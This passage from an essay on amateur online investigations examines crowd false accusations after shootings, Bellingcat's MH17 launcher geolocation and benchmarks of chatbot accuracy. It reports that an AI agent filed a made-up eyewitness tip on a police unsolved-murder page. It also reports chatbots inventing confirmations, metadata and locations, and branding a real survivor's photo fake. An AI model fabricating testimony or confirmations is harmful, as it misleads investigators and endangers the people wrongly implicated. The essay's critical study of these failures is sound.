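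Other answers had no visible connection to any rumor. Grok described the video of al Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a parking lot. It identified a photo of him as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas and, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* (2025), claimed that the man's family, the Times of Israel and CNN had confirmed this. It mistook footage of another scene from the attack for a cyclone, and The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that it withdrew the claim only after a user pressed it to look again. One article collected by the AI Incident Database noted that Grok seemed to be glitching that Sunday morning and was giving irrelevant answers to other questions too, so Bondi may exaggerate how often Grok made such mistakes at the time. Better information wouldn't have prevented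 all of them, because accurate reporting can displace a false rumor in a chatbot's search results but doesn't help a chatbot that can't recognize what is in a video.

The false accusation that AI contributed to most directly was against a victim, the human rights lawyer Arsen Ostrovsky. He had given interviews at the scene with blood on his face, and conspiracy theorists called him a "crisis actor", meaning someone paid to pose as a casualty. Users shared a Grok reply that labeled a genuine photo of the bloodied survivor as staged or fake. Others circulated an AI-generated picture of someone painting the blood onto his face. Together, the reply and the picture could look like two pieces of evidence that he had faked his injuries.

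The worst accusation of the day seems not to have involved AI. A Pakistani man living in New South Wales had the same name as one of the alleged attackers, and people shared his photo as a picture of the gunman. India-based accounts promoted the photo heavily, and CBS News picked it up. He told The Guardian that his life had become a "nightmare". Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also made an error without a chatbot when he initially told journalists that a Jewish bystander had wrestled the gun away.

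### Invented crimes and an invented witness

Generative AI can also present amateurs with events that never happened. Elizabeth Hernandez, a reporter at The Denver Post, learned of a supposed decade-old murder in Littleton, Colorado, when her newsroom received a flurry of tips. The people writing in had watched a 26-minute YouTube video about a husband, his stepson and a secret affair, which had almost two million views. Some asked why the Post had never covered the case. Hernandez told 404 Media, in *A 'True Crime' Documentary Series Has Millions of Views*, that the video's narration was stilted and its hazy pictures didn't look like Littleton. She called several law enforcement officials, who confirmed that there had been no such murder. The video was part of a series whose creator had used AI to make up all the killings.

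The viewers were sensible to take the story to a newspaper. Some had noticed that nobody else had reported it, but they took this as a failure by the press when it was the best sign that the crime was fictional. Because the video invented both the culprit and the victim, the harm was mostly a reporter's wasted time. A fictional murderer could still share a name with a real resident of the town where the video is set, which is how the man in New South Wales came to harm.

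In a more recent case, an AI model submitted a false tip about a real murder. In July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was the Philadelphia police department's site for unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case." Claude claimed to remember seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out filling in forms.

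The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. The tip also named nobody and offered no description of its own, so it could hardly have incriminated anyone. Anthropic found the incident on September 28 and told the department on October 7, almost twelve weeks after the tip. No amateur was involved, but many amateurs now use agents like this one, and investigators could have mistaken a more specific tip for corroboration. They treat an eyewitness account as independent of other evidence, but one that an LLM composed from the case page isn't independent of what that page reports.

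### Whether newer chatbots do better

False accusations still spread online after deadly events in the fall of 2026, though it is harder to find a chatbot's role in them. On October 15 a 16-year-old killed three children and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon. A post on X that day said that police "have confirmed the identity of the shooter", gave a name and asked people to spread it. The fact-checking site Lead Stories reported that police had released no name and that the one in the post was wrong. A second post illustrated the shooting with a picture of an unrelated person, which Lead Stories traced to a sheriff's office website in Virginia. Two days after the shooting, a pickup truck went onto a soccer field in Wichita, Kansas, killing a man and a six-year-old boy. An X user named a local sheriff's deputy as the driver, and the sheriff's office denied it the same day, according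 to Lead Stories.

Lead Stories' checks on Bend and Wichita mention no chatbot confirming the false names, which is weak evidence of improvement. Chatbots may now be more careful, but it's also possible that few people asked them, or that the fact-checkers looked at the posts and not the replies. A careful chatbot could have handled the Bend post, because the post made a claim that anyone could check. The police chief had given the suspect's age and home town at a press conference, but not his name.

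Repeating only reputable outlets would have worked less well. The Washington Post, citing sources, identified the Bend gunman the next day with his first and last names swapped, and a county spokesperson later gave the correct order. A chatbot that accurately repeated the Post's report would have spread the wrong name.

The fullest test from 2026 is by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026). From February its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing articles that debunked them, and again afterward. They logged 39 major errors in five months but did not say how many questions they had asked. Most of the errors concerned whether images were authentic or where a video came from, and none of those listed named the wrong person as a criminal. The second round of questions matters for breaking news because several chatbots corrected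 themselves once an article existed, often citing it. Some corrections were still flawed. Grok, for example, withdrew a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly stated that he wasn't the mayor of New York.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said that current Gemini "consistently debunked" the same claims on its website. OpenAI also said that the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience. These are fair points about the older models, but Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could already find debunking articles online. A chatbot that answers correctly once fact-checkers have published their findings may still give wrong answers an hour after a shooting. Newer models are probably better at judging sources and at saying that police have named nobody, but the published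 cases from late 2026 don't establish how much better.

Some people use chatbots as part of a hoax. Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026) describes a self-labeled parody account that posts fake screenshots of newspaper headlines, with captions asking Grok whether the story is real. The question makes the poster look like a skeptic, and everyone who stops to read the answer also sees the fake headline.

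### Rumors without chatbots

One objection to this view is that crowds accused innocent people long before chatbots existed. Twitter users accused Sunil Tripathi without any help from AI. Internet users have blamed the comedian Sam Hyde for so many shootings that it has become a running joke, sometimes changing his name to suit the location. They blamed "Samzuki Hydaiko" for the assassination of Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022 and "Semen Hydenko" for the attack on the Crimean bridge that October, a month before ChatGPT launched. "Samantha Hyde" appeared again after a mass shooting in Minneapolis in September 2026, this time with an image that Lead Stories found had signs of digital modification. Since late 2023, users have also blamed several American mass shootings on "Sahil Omar", a migrant who doesn't exist.

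This reply is right about where most false names come from, but it doesn't settle whether chatbots make them spread further. The rumor about Tripathi was already hours old when a tweet that seemed to confirm it made it spread widely. Pessimists claim that a chatbot can now supply that kind of apparent confirmation for any rumor, to anyone who asks.

That claim can be tested because Grok's replies on X are public and timestamped. A researcher could count the posts naming Mallinson in ten-minute blocks, as Starbird and colleagues did for Tripathi, and look for a jump after each of Grok's replies. A jump alone wouldn't show that Grok caused it, because people tend to ask Grok about a rumor when it is already taking off. The researcher would need to compare it with rumors that were growing just as fast when Grok replied that nobody had confirmed the name. An experiment could avoid this problem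 by showing people the same invented rumor with a confirming reply, a doubtful reply or no reply, and asking whether they would share it. Tracing who first posted a name would also help, because a chatbot bears more responsibility for a name if it was the first to post it.

The largest gap in the evidence is the number of correct answers. CBS News, NewsGuard and AFP all collected errors, and Google told both CBS News and NewsGuard that the "vast majority" of queries about the shooting returned accurate responses. Suppose users ask a chatbot about a false name 1,000 times and it correctly says 990 times that police have named no one. It does net harm only if each wrong answer causes more than 99 times as many extra shares as each right answer prevents. If it is right 900 times, the threshold falls to nine. A ratio of nine is easy to believe, because people are more likely to share a screenshot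 of an exciting wrong answer than one saying "police have not named a suspect". Even 99 is possible when one reply can reach millions of people. But the net effect of Grok's answers about Kirk's killer can't be estimated from its ten wrong posts until someone also counts how often it told users that nobody knew yet who the killer was.

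## The view that careful method decides the outcome

Many of the people who asked Grok about Charlie Kirk's killer were probably trying to check a rumor before passing it on. The check failed because Grok was relying on the same posts. People who hold the third view think failures like this explain most of the record. They argue that amateurs are reliable when they follow a sound checking procedure and unreliable when they don't, whatever tools they use. Neither the Doe Network nor the Boston forum relied on AI, but the Doe Network checks each proposed match in private, while users of the Boston forum could publicly accuse someone as soon as they noticed a resemblance.

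If this view is right, AI speeds up both careful and careless investigators, and the careless ones reach wrong conclusions sooner. Teaching people to check their findings would then matter more than improving chatbots.

### The steps in order

Professionals have written the procedure down several times. The most formal version is OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the UN human rights office produced with the University of California, Berkeley, mainly for people investigating war crimes and human rights abuses. It has six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators go around this cycle again whenever a find raises a new question. *Citizen Media Research and Verification*, a framework for human rights researchers, starts with saving the material and then moves to its metadata,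 meaning the information attached to a file, such as when a camera recorded it. For a photo or video from a breaking event, the combined procedure looks roughly like this:

1. Save the original. Posts can vanish within hours, so the investigator downloads the file itself, notes the address and the time, and keeps one copy untouched.
2. Find its provenance. The investigator searches for earlier copies, since a picture that was online last year can't show yesterday's attack, and then looks at who posted the earliest one.
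3. Establish the place. Distinctive features suggest a location on a map or satellite image. The investigator then works out what else ought to be visible if that location is right, and looks for it. This second part matters more, because many roads will match a video on one or two points.
4. Establish the time. Once the place is certain, the direction of a shadow gives the time of day. Weather records and other people's footage can confirm the date.
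5. Seek corroboration, such as a witness account or a satellite image.
6. State the confidence. OHCHR asks investigators to record facts, assumptions and unknowns separately from the start and not to overstate conclusions.
7. Have someone else repeat the work, starting from the saved file and not from the first person's notes.
8. Decide whether naming anyone is necessary.

Investigators also need to keep several explanations open throughout. OHCHR advises them to develop more than one working hypothesis and to run several searches on different search engines, because the results depend on the wording, the device and its location. The Boston crowd instead focused on one explanation, looking for similarities between Sunil Tripathi and the man in the FBI's photos.

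People most often skip the last step, because by then they have an answer and want to publish it. Under Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020), researchers do not publish images to scandalize private individuals, and the group shares its datasets only for purposes that fit its goals. However, *Policy considerations of open-source intelligence* (2025), a study of Bellingcat's investigations, notes arguments that some of the most popular open-source platforms sometimes treat safety as secondary.

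### Tracing the launcher that shot down Flight MH17

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Suspicion soon fell on a Buk, a tracked vehicle that fires missiles at aircraft, because local people had posted pictures of one. Volunteers and Bellingcat, a site that had launched that week, tried to work out where and when the pictures were taken. They used satellite maps, street-level photos and one another's observations, but no chatbots or other generative AI.

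The first video supposedly showed the launcher in Snizhne, a separatist-held town. It quickly disappeared from YouTube, but Bellingcat had already downloaded it, according to its *Geolocating the Missile Launcher Linked to the Downing of MH17* (2014). The road had two carriageways with trees between them, which seemed unusual for Snizhne. Bellingcat asked its Twitter followers where the road was, and several pointed to a stretch south of the town center with the same layout and a slight bend.

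That was only a lead. The camera had clearly been higher than the buildings to the south, so if the location was right, there had to be a hill or a tall building to the north. The map showed apartment blocks but no hill nearby. A camera in those blocks should have captured three trees by the bend, two junctions with a tree between them, and a red roof, and the satellite image showed all of them. Bellingcat still called the location only "likely" and described the vehicle as what people claimed was the launcher.

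Bellingcat checked the other pictures in much the same way. The earliest copy it could find of a photo from the town of Torez was a post on the Russian social network VK at 8:09 p.m. on the day of the crash. It suspected that someone had deleted an earlier copy from a local page, so it never fully established the provenance. It did use the shadows to estimate that the photo was taken at about 12:30 p.m. The sun was due south of Torez at about 12:32 that day, so shadows pointed almost exactly north. Around midday in July they turn by about half a degree a minute, so misjudging a shadow's direction by five degrees changes the estimate by only ten minutes.

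The sightings in Torez were unusually well corroborated. Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists Buk* (2014) lists tweets from 12:07, 12:15 and 12:26 p.m. that described a missile launcher and its convoy passing through the town. The missile hit the plane at about 4:20 p.m., so nobody could have written those tweets to frame someone for the crash. Reporters from The Guardian and BuzzFeed visited Torez five days later, and residents confirmed the time and the route.

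The times of other images stayed uncertain. Paris Match published a photo of the launcher in Donetsk and gave its time as about 11 a.m., and Bellingcat at first thought the shadows fitted. A blogger later used the shadows to put it between 10 and 10:15, and Bellingcat's *MH17* (2015) reports both estimates. A now-deleted tweet put a video from the town of Zuhres at 11:40, but Bellingcat wrote that it couldn't verify this. The video's location was more certain, because three news teams later went there and confirmed it.

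Bellingcat also had to check material from the two governments, each with an interest in the answer. Ukraine's interior ministry published a video of a launcher with at least one missile missing and said it was filmed in separatist-held Luhansk the morning after the crash. Russia's defense ministry replied that a billboard in the video placed it in Krasnoarmeysk, a town under Ukrainian control. Investigators located the billboard in Luhansk, and a resident photographed it. Its text differed from what the Russian ministry had quoted.

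Bellingcat then looked into where the launcher had come from. Russian civilians had filmed a military convoy in late June, and one of its launchers had a partly obscured three-digit number that began with 3 and ended with 2. Its markings, a burn mark and the damage to the rubber skirt above its tracks matched the launcher in the Donetsk photo, except for one kink in the skirt. An investigator who wanted the match to be true could have ignored the kink. Bellingcat reasoned that it might be a tear bending outward, which a flattened photo would distort, and then found more pictures that showed such a tear. None of the other launchers it compared came close to matching. The convoy belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. The Dutch-led Joint Investigation Team, which ran the criminal investigation, publicly traced the launcher to the same brigade in 2018.

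Bellingcat identified more than 200 of the brigade's soldiers from social media but gave most of this research only to the official investigators. A belief that someone served in the unit falls far short of evidence that he fired the missile, and thousands of angry readers might have ignored the difference.

The volunteers made mistakes and corrected some of them in public. Bellingcat's *Examining the MH17 Launch Smoke Photographs* (2015) carries a note admitting an error about a tweet's time stamp, which Twitter displays differently depending on the reader's settings. Some of the work was also very slow. A Ukrainian military video from the day before the crash showed a Buk, and many people, especially in the Russian media, thought it damning for Ukraine. Bellingcat took 19 months to locate the scene, according to First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17*, and it turned out to be a camp more than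 150 kilometers from the crash site.

In one case, volunteers corrected professional investigators. In October 2017 the Joint Investigation Team published a new photo of the launcher, "probably" taken in the town of Makeevka. Bellingcat's *New MH17 Photograph Geolocated to Donetsk* (2017) recounts how the group asked its readers for help. A witness's old post had described the launcher stopping at a particular junction in Donetsk, and volunteers matched two trees, a gate, a rock and notches in the curb with older street-level images of the spot. By the next day, someone in Donetsk had photographed the same spot, which settled where the photo was taken. The team had named the wrong town, but by writing "probably" it had at least told readers that the location was uncertain.

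### What the court added

In November 2022 a Dutch court ruled that a Buk missile fired from a farm field near the village of Pervomaiskyi had brought down the plane. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) traces the launcher along the route the volunteers had mapped, from Donetsk through Zuhres and Torez to Snizhne. It also places a picture on Illicha Avenue in Donetsk, the street Bellingcat's readers had identified in 2017.

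The judges had much better evidence than the volunteers. Forensic scientists examined the camera and memory card behind one set of smoke photos and found no sign of tampering in the pictures, and meteorologists verified the time. Each set of photos gave only a direction, but lines drawn from the two viewpoints, in Torez and Snizhne, crossed just west of Pervomaiskyi. A witness described the launch. Phone-mast records matched intercepted calls about moving the launcher, and a fragment in a crew member's body had the bow-tie shape specific to a Buk warhead.

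According to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, the court sentenced three men to life imprisonment in their absence and found the evidence against a fourth, also absent, insufficient. The convictions rested largely on intercepted calls that no volunteer had collected. Even with those calls, the court couldn't establish what the launcher's crew had done or who had ordered them to fire. Open-source work had shown where the launcher came from and went, but that is much easier than showing who was responsible.

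The witness evidence also shows how hard it is to guarantee that sources are independent. In its closing speech, the Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2021) said a witness near the launch field believed he had seen painted-over digits on the launcher, one of them perhaps a 2. This fits Bellingcat's finding, but pictures of the launcher had been public since the week of the crash, so he might have been remembering a photo.

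The court's treatment of the Russian arms maker Almaz-Antey is the strongest support in the case for having someone repeat the work. Although the company designed the Buk, the court gave its calculation of a different launch area no weight because other experts couldn't follow or reproduce it. A volunteer who tells a stranger to compare the red roof at point 3 can be more persuasive than a manufacturer that doesn't explain its formula.

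### Where AI fits into the steps

AI is safe in this procedure when someone can easily compare its output with the original, but it breaks the procedure when its output replaces the original. Under Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices*, information from an anonymous source is only a lead until somebody validates it by objective, open-source or reproducible methods, a rule that would also suit information from chatbots.

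Archiving posts is probably the safest use of AI in an amateur investigation, since an agent can save hundreds of them before their owners delete them, and the saved files are themselves the evidence. But the UN human rights office (OHCHR) generally prefers collecting items one by one, because people who collect in bulk may not know what private information they hold.

The method breaks down most seriously when someone keeps a chatbot's summary instead of the original. A summary of the Snizhne video might read "a Buk missile launcher drives south through Snizhne". That is accurate but useless for verification, because it omits the details that made the claim testable: the trees, the bend, the red roof and the height of the camera. AI enhancement does the same damage to a picture. The middle digit of the launcher's number was obscured, and an image generator asked to sharpen it would have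 drawn a clear digit, probably the wrong one.

To help trace provenance, a chatbot can translate posts and suggest search terms in Ukrainian or Russian, but it tends to cite the page where it found a claim, which may be far removed from the original source. To help identify the place, it can propose a location, as Bellingcat's Twitter followers did. Bellingcat has tested chatbots on this task. A wrong proposal does little harm if a person then looks for the features that ought to be there, but the check loses its value if the investigator asks the same chatbot whether its suggestion is right. To help establish the time, an LLM can write a short program that calculates the sun's position, and anyone can rerun the program and compare the result with an almanac.

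Using chatbots for corroboration is more dangerous, because three that agree may all be drawing on the same posts. Image generators have also weakened arguments like the Dutch court's, that nobody could have fabricated so much evidence of different types so quickly and consistently. A forger could now produce the pictures in an afternoon, but the tweets from before the crash, the satellite images and the examined memory card would still be hard to fake.

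When an investigator uses an LLM to write up a finding, it can easily change "probably taken in Makeevka" to "taken in Makeevka" because the shorter sentence reads better. A human editor could make the same mistake, but the investigator can catch it by comparing the draft with the notes.

LLMs fit careful method worst when someone else needs to repeat the work. Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators record the tools they use, and either they or the developers must be able to explain any automated process in court. Nobody can yet fully explain why a large model gave one answer and not another, and the same question may get a different answer another time. An investigator can avoid the problem by using the model only to find material and then establishing each fact without it, so that others can repeat the work without the model. The decision to name a person should also stay with a human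 who can be held accountable for it.

Professional reporters have adopted these tools unevenly. CNTI (2026), a journalism research center, attributes this to poor data, a lack of technical expertise, cost and the need to keep sources confidential, among other reasons. Confidentiality should worry amateurs too, since someone who pastes a witness's private message into a chatbot has shared it with an outside company.

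### Students working under experts

Bellingcat's MH17 volunteers were enthusiasts, some of them very skilled, so their work doesn't show that ordinary people can learn the method. Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024), in *OSINT Research Studios*, tried teaching it to 30 computer science students at two American universities. The students spent the first half of a semester learning to find material and then to verify it by researching who posted it, checking claims, analyzing images and geolocating them. In the second half, a fact-checker, a law enforcement officer, a human rights investigator and two journalists each brought a real, ongoing case to a 75-minute class.

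The students worked in teams of three or four and had an hour to search. They entered each find in a form, which the researchers changed during the semester to require an archived copy of any social media post. The expert read the entries as they arrived and wrote comments, in one case asking "Is there any quick verification you can do" to confirm that a scene was in Brussels. The students were not allowed to hack or to contact the people under investigation. Across the five sessions they made 196 submissions, and the experts gave detailed comments on 112.

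In the law enforcement officer's session, students looked for social media pictures and videos of people or vehicles in a certain mountain range between certain dates. They submitted 29 leads, while an earlier open call to the public had brought in 15. The officer was very happy with the results and said the work would have taken one person all day, if not longer.

Thirty students working for an hour put in about 30 hours of labor, compared with perhaps eight or ten for the officer, so they were faster but not more efficient. The comparison with the public is also weak, because the 29 are submissions, not confirmed leads, and people answering a public appeal may have sent only what they already had, while the students searched systematically. A better comparison would have given the same hour and instructions to people without training.

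The experts had reservations. Only some of the submissions were exactly what they had asked for. One team would usefully note that a scene was in front of the Trump hotel, while another wrote "signs" or "a building". Some students pasted in news articles without checking them, and some footage fell outside the dates. In the busiest session, the expert found it hard to comment on the 71 submissions fast enough. The fact-checker said he would still feel he had to check claims himself. The students rated their own submissions highly, averaging between 1.67 and 1.93 out of 2, and these ratings didn't noticeably change over the semester.

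One of the journalists had previously asked the Twitter followers of an OSINT organization for pictures of the Capitol riot and received many "junk links", probably from people who wanted to slow the investigation down. He didn't worry about this with the students, perhaps less because they were trained than because their teacher knew who they were. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues didn't measure how many submissions were accurate and had no untrained group for comparison, so the study can't separate the effects of training, supervision and knowing who the students were. It shows that novices can be useful to an expert who checks their work, but not whether they would be reliable working alone, as most amateurs do.

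### The people who never follow a procedure

The main objection to this view is that hardly anyone investigating a shooting from a phone has heard of these steps. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that the Berkeley Protocol "reads like a law" and is of little use to journalists, and that most handbooks teach tools rather than method. A document that doesn't suit journalists is unlikely to suit amateurs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that even organized OSINT volunteers get only minimal active training.

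As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each post a conclusion about an event. Fifty follow the steps and are wrong 2% of the time, and the other 950 don't and are wrong 30% of the time. The careful group posts one wrong conclusion, and the rest post 285. A tool that made the careful people perfect would remove one error out of 286. Persuading 50 more people to follow the steps would remove 14 and leave 272.

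Defenders of the view can reply that not everyone in a crowd needs to check, only the few people whose posts the others pass on. The Sedition Hunters worked this way. This is a good answer for investigations that last months, but a much weaker one for the first night, before the crowd has such people to rely on. Bellingcat's readers were fast when they placed the 2017 photo within a day, but a false name can spread within minutes, as the Tripathi rumor did. Careful method on that night means publishing nothing yet, but someone who has just found an exciting name doesn't want to wait.

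This view also risks being circular. If people explain every failure by saying that the investigator didn't really follow the method, no failure can count against the method. For example, the Boston forum's moderators didn't enforce their own rule against naming suspects without evidence, which could be counted as a failure of the method or of the people using it. A fair test would fix the steps in advance, randomly assign people to learn them or not, give both groups the same case and count the errors. An experiment described by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues came close to this for a complex web-search task. Every kind of training beat no training, and studying experts' examples helped most. That is decent evidence that people can learn to search better, but little evidence about whether they can learn to withhold a suspect's name.

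The weakest part of the view is the phrase "whatever tools they use", because tools affect which steps people take. The Sedition Hunters' face-search tool contained no names, so its users couldn't go straight from a face to an accusation. The students' form rejected posts without an archived copy. A chatbot could also encourage careful steps. If a user asked whether a man in a photo was the gunman, it could ask where the photo came from, point out that all the accusations trace back to one account, and decline to confirm the name. But it could instead return a neat report with sources and a confidence level, which would look as if somebody had carried out all eight steps. Many people will never read a manual, so a chatbot's default responses will largely determine the method they use.

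## How accurate AI tools are at investigators' tasks

A neat report from a chatbot does less harm if its conclusions are usually right, and the three views differ first on how often they are. Optimists can tolerate more mistakes than pessimists can because they expect people to check the output before posting it. Researchers have tested chatbots on three tasks that amateurs often give them: geolocation, tracing a published photo to its source, and judging whether a claim is true. These tests go out of date quickly, and none includes the strongest models on sale in December 2026, so even the latest results may understate the accuracy an amateur can now get.

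### Geolocation

Chatbots were nearly useless at geolocation when Bellingcat first tested them in 2023. For *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, Bellingcat gave Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard photos of Canadian city centers, along with the city and the date, and asked for exact coordinates. Bing placed Edmonton's city hall at a bridge that wasn't in the picture. For a photo of an Ottawa street corner, it gave a camera model and exposure settings that weren't in the file, linked to a photo album that didn't exist, and listed a "Parliament Hill" sign that wasn't there. Its coordinates were only a few hundred meters off, so a user who checked only the map might have thought the method worked. Bellingcat suspected that Bing had found descriptions of how researchers geolocate photos and had written its answer as if it had followed them.

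By 2025 the best chatbots were useful for working out where a photo was taken. In June of that year Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its own travel photos and compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the newer models to an electric whisk, which works faster but still leaves the cook to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

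Two months later Bellingcat ran the trial again with newer models and the 20 photos it hadn't yet published, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine, did best, and that GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the ChatGPT model that had won in June. One photo showed a beach hotel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models had recognized the Netherlands but chosen Scheveningen, which also has a Ferris wheel. The strongest versions of GPT-5 chose France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk. With 20 photos, a single one can move a model's average by up to half a point, so small differences between models mean little. OpenAI had withdrawn o4-mini-high when it released GPT-5, so ChatGPT users who relied on it were left with a model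 that did worse on this test.

A model may do well on a photo because it saw that photo, or one very like it, in training. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues avoided this in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (early 2026) by using unpublished private photos, mostly from Europe. With a simple prompt, the best of the nine models they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, named the right country for 93% of photos, came within 50 km for 78% and found the exact place for 66%. They collected 100 photos, but almost every percentage they report corresponds to a whole number of photos out of 41 (27 of 41 is 66%, and 38 of 41 is 93%), so the scores may cover only 41 photos. If so, the margin of error on the 66% is about 15 points either way.

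In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to locate a photo of a small harbor in Marzamemi, Sicily. When asked to reason step by step, it chose Tyre in Lebanon, citing palm trees, warm evening light, a flat-roofed building and vans common around the Mediterranean. With a different prompt, it mistook a red building on an islet for a Greek chapel and chose Crete. Most of these clues fitted its answers, but they would also have fitted much of the Mediterranean coast.

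GeoGuessr is an online game in which players guess where a Google Street View image was taken, and its champions are among the best people at locating images. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with three players from the top 0.01%, including the 2025 world champion, Radu Casapu. Two of the players named the right country about 97% of the time and the third 90%. The best models were about level with the third player: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%, Gemini 3 Pro 90% and GPT-5 88%. The players had a compass, which the models didn't. Small models that people can run on their own computers scored between 58% and 69%.

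The most recent test, *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang et al., November 2026), let 23 models turn, zoom and move through an offline copy of Street View. On 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championships, Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the models, averaging 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better finalist in each round averaged 4,770. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, since the players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

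The points are calculated with an estimate of the game's own formula, 5,000 × e^(−10d/14,917), where d is the distance in kilometers between the guess and the right spot. The averages correspond to misses of about 207 km for Claude and 70 km for the players. A guess 100 km away still earns 4,676 of the 5,000 possible points. A guess that close can show that a video wasn't filmed in the country a post claims, but it doesn't identify the street. When Mao and colleagues asked for the name of the place, the five strongest models got the country right 82% to 89% of the time and the street right on three to five of only 11 questions (27% to 45%).

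Models did worst at finding particular objects. For example, Mao and colleagues asked them to walk toward a stoplight and read a sign, or to count objects of one kind along a route. No model got more than 35% right. Bellingcat's check of the Snizhne video depended on finding particular objects, so a chatbot is better at proposing a location than at confirming one.

Some of the failures came from running out of steps rather than from poor vision. Claude Fable 5, which tied for first place at finding objects, used up all 40 steps in 15 of the 42 championship rounds and came 11th there. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher, 4,646, when the researchers removed its ability to move. Web search helped models that would otherwise have given no answer and hurt those that spent all their steps searching. The same models could probably do better with better management of their steps. Anthropic's *Measuring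 tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which included tests of locating people from fragmentary information, found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only a few highly trained experts could do before.

### Tracing a photo to its source

A published news photo has a known place, date and photographer, which a fact-checker can usually find by running a reverse image search and following the links. In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, gave ten such photos to seven chatbots and asked for these facts. Only 14 of the 280 answers got all three right, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). GPT-5, released during the study, did best but succeeded just over a quarter of the time.

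The chatbots mostly failed because they searched differently from reverse image search tools, which turn a picture's colors, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for matches. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for those words, which also fitted other pictures. One chatbot mistook a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Kharkiv, Ukraine, apparently because both had a partly collapsed ceiling.

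A photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain, shows how one wrong inference can lead to another. Perplexity, an AI search engine, picked out a Spanish license plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water. It searched for floods that matched, found the right city and date, and then looked for photographers who had covered that flood. Grok picked out many of the same clues, but it also noticed a shirt with the words "Venice Beach", took it as evidence of the location and settled on Venice, Italy. It then looked for the photographer of the wrong flood. Across the experiment, the chatbots got the location right most often, the date less often and the photographer least often.

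If an answer takes five inferences, each 90% likely to be right provided the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or 59%. Investigators reduce this risk by corroborating their inferences. For example, Bellingcat worked out the time of the Torez photo from its shadows, and tweets supported the result. A chatbot's later steps usually depend on its earlier ones, so a long answer can look better supported than a short one but be less reliable.

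In a test with ten real photos, every chatbot labeled at least one as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza because it couldn't find the picture in any reputable outlet. Mistakes like these are dangerous to the people in the photos. After the Bondi Beach attack, for example, a Grok reply helped people accuse a bloodied survivor of faking his injuries.

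One advantage of describing a picture in words is that it works on pictures with no earlier copies online. Most of the chatbots read out-of-focus signs in a photo of a Los Angeles protest and used them to find the exact location. A reverse image search can't find where a video was filmed if a bystander posted it five minutes ago.

Newer models still made similar mistakes in 2026. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT and all three Gemini models misidentified a video of a September 2025 march as showing one held the following May. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated the claim after Full Fact had published a correction. Asked about a clip of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT replied that it matched footage posted by an Israeli news outlet on October 26, 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv as the location. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had supplied links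 to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If ChatGPT couldn't open the video, it had only the surrounding text to go on, but it should have said so instead of naming a street, which suggested it had seen the video.

### Judging whether a claim is true

Chatbots do much better with claims that other people have already investigated. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a mid-July 2026 audit by NPR and NewsGuard. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally, for example, whether an event had happened, and the other assumed the story was true and asked why it happened. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the story at the start, analyzed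 the premise or sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

On average, the chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. Some of the failures were partial. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which never published it. It didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

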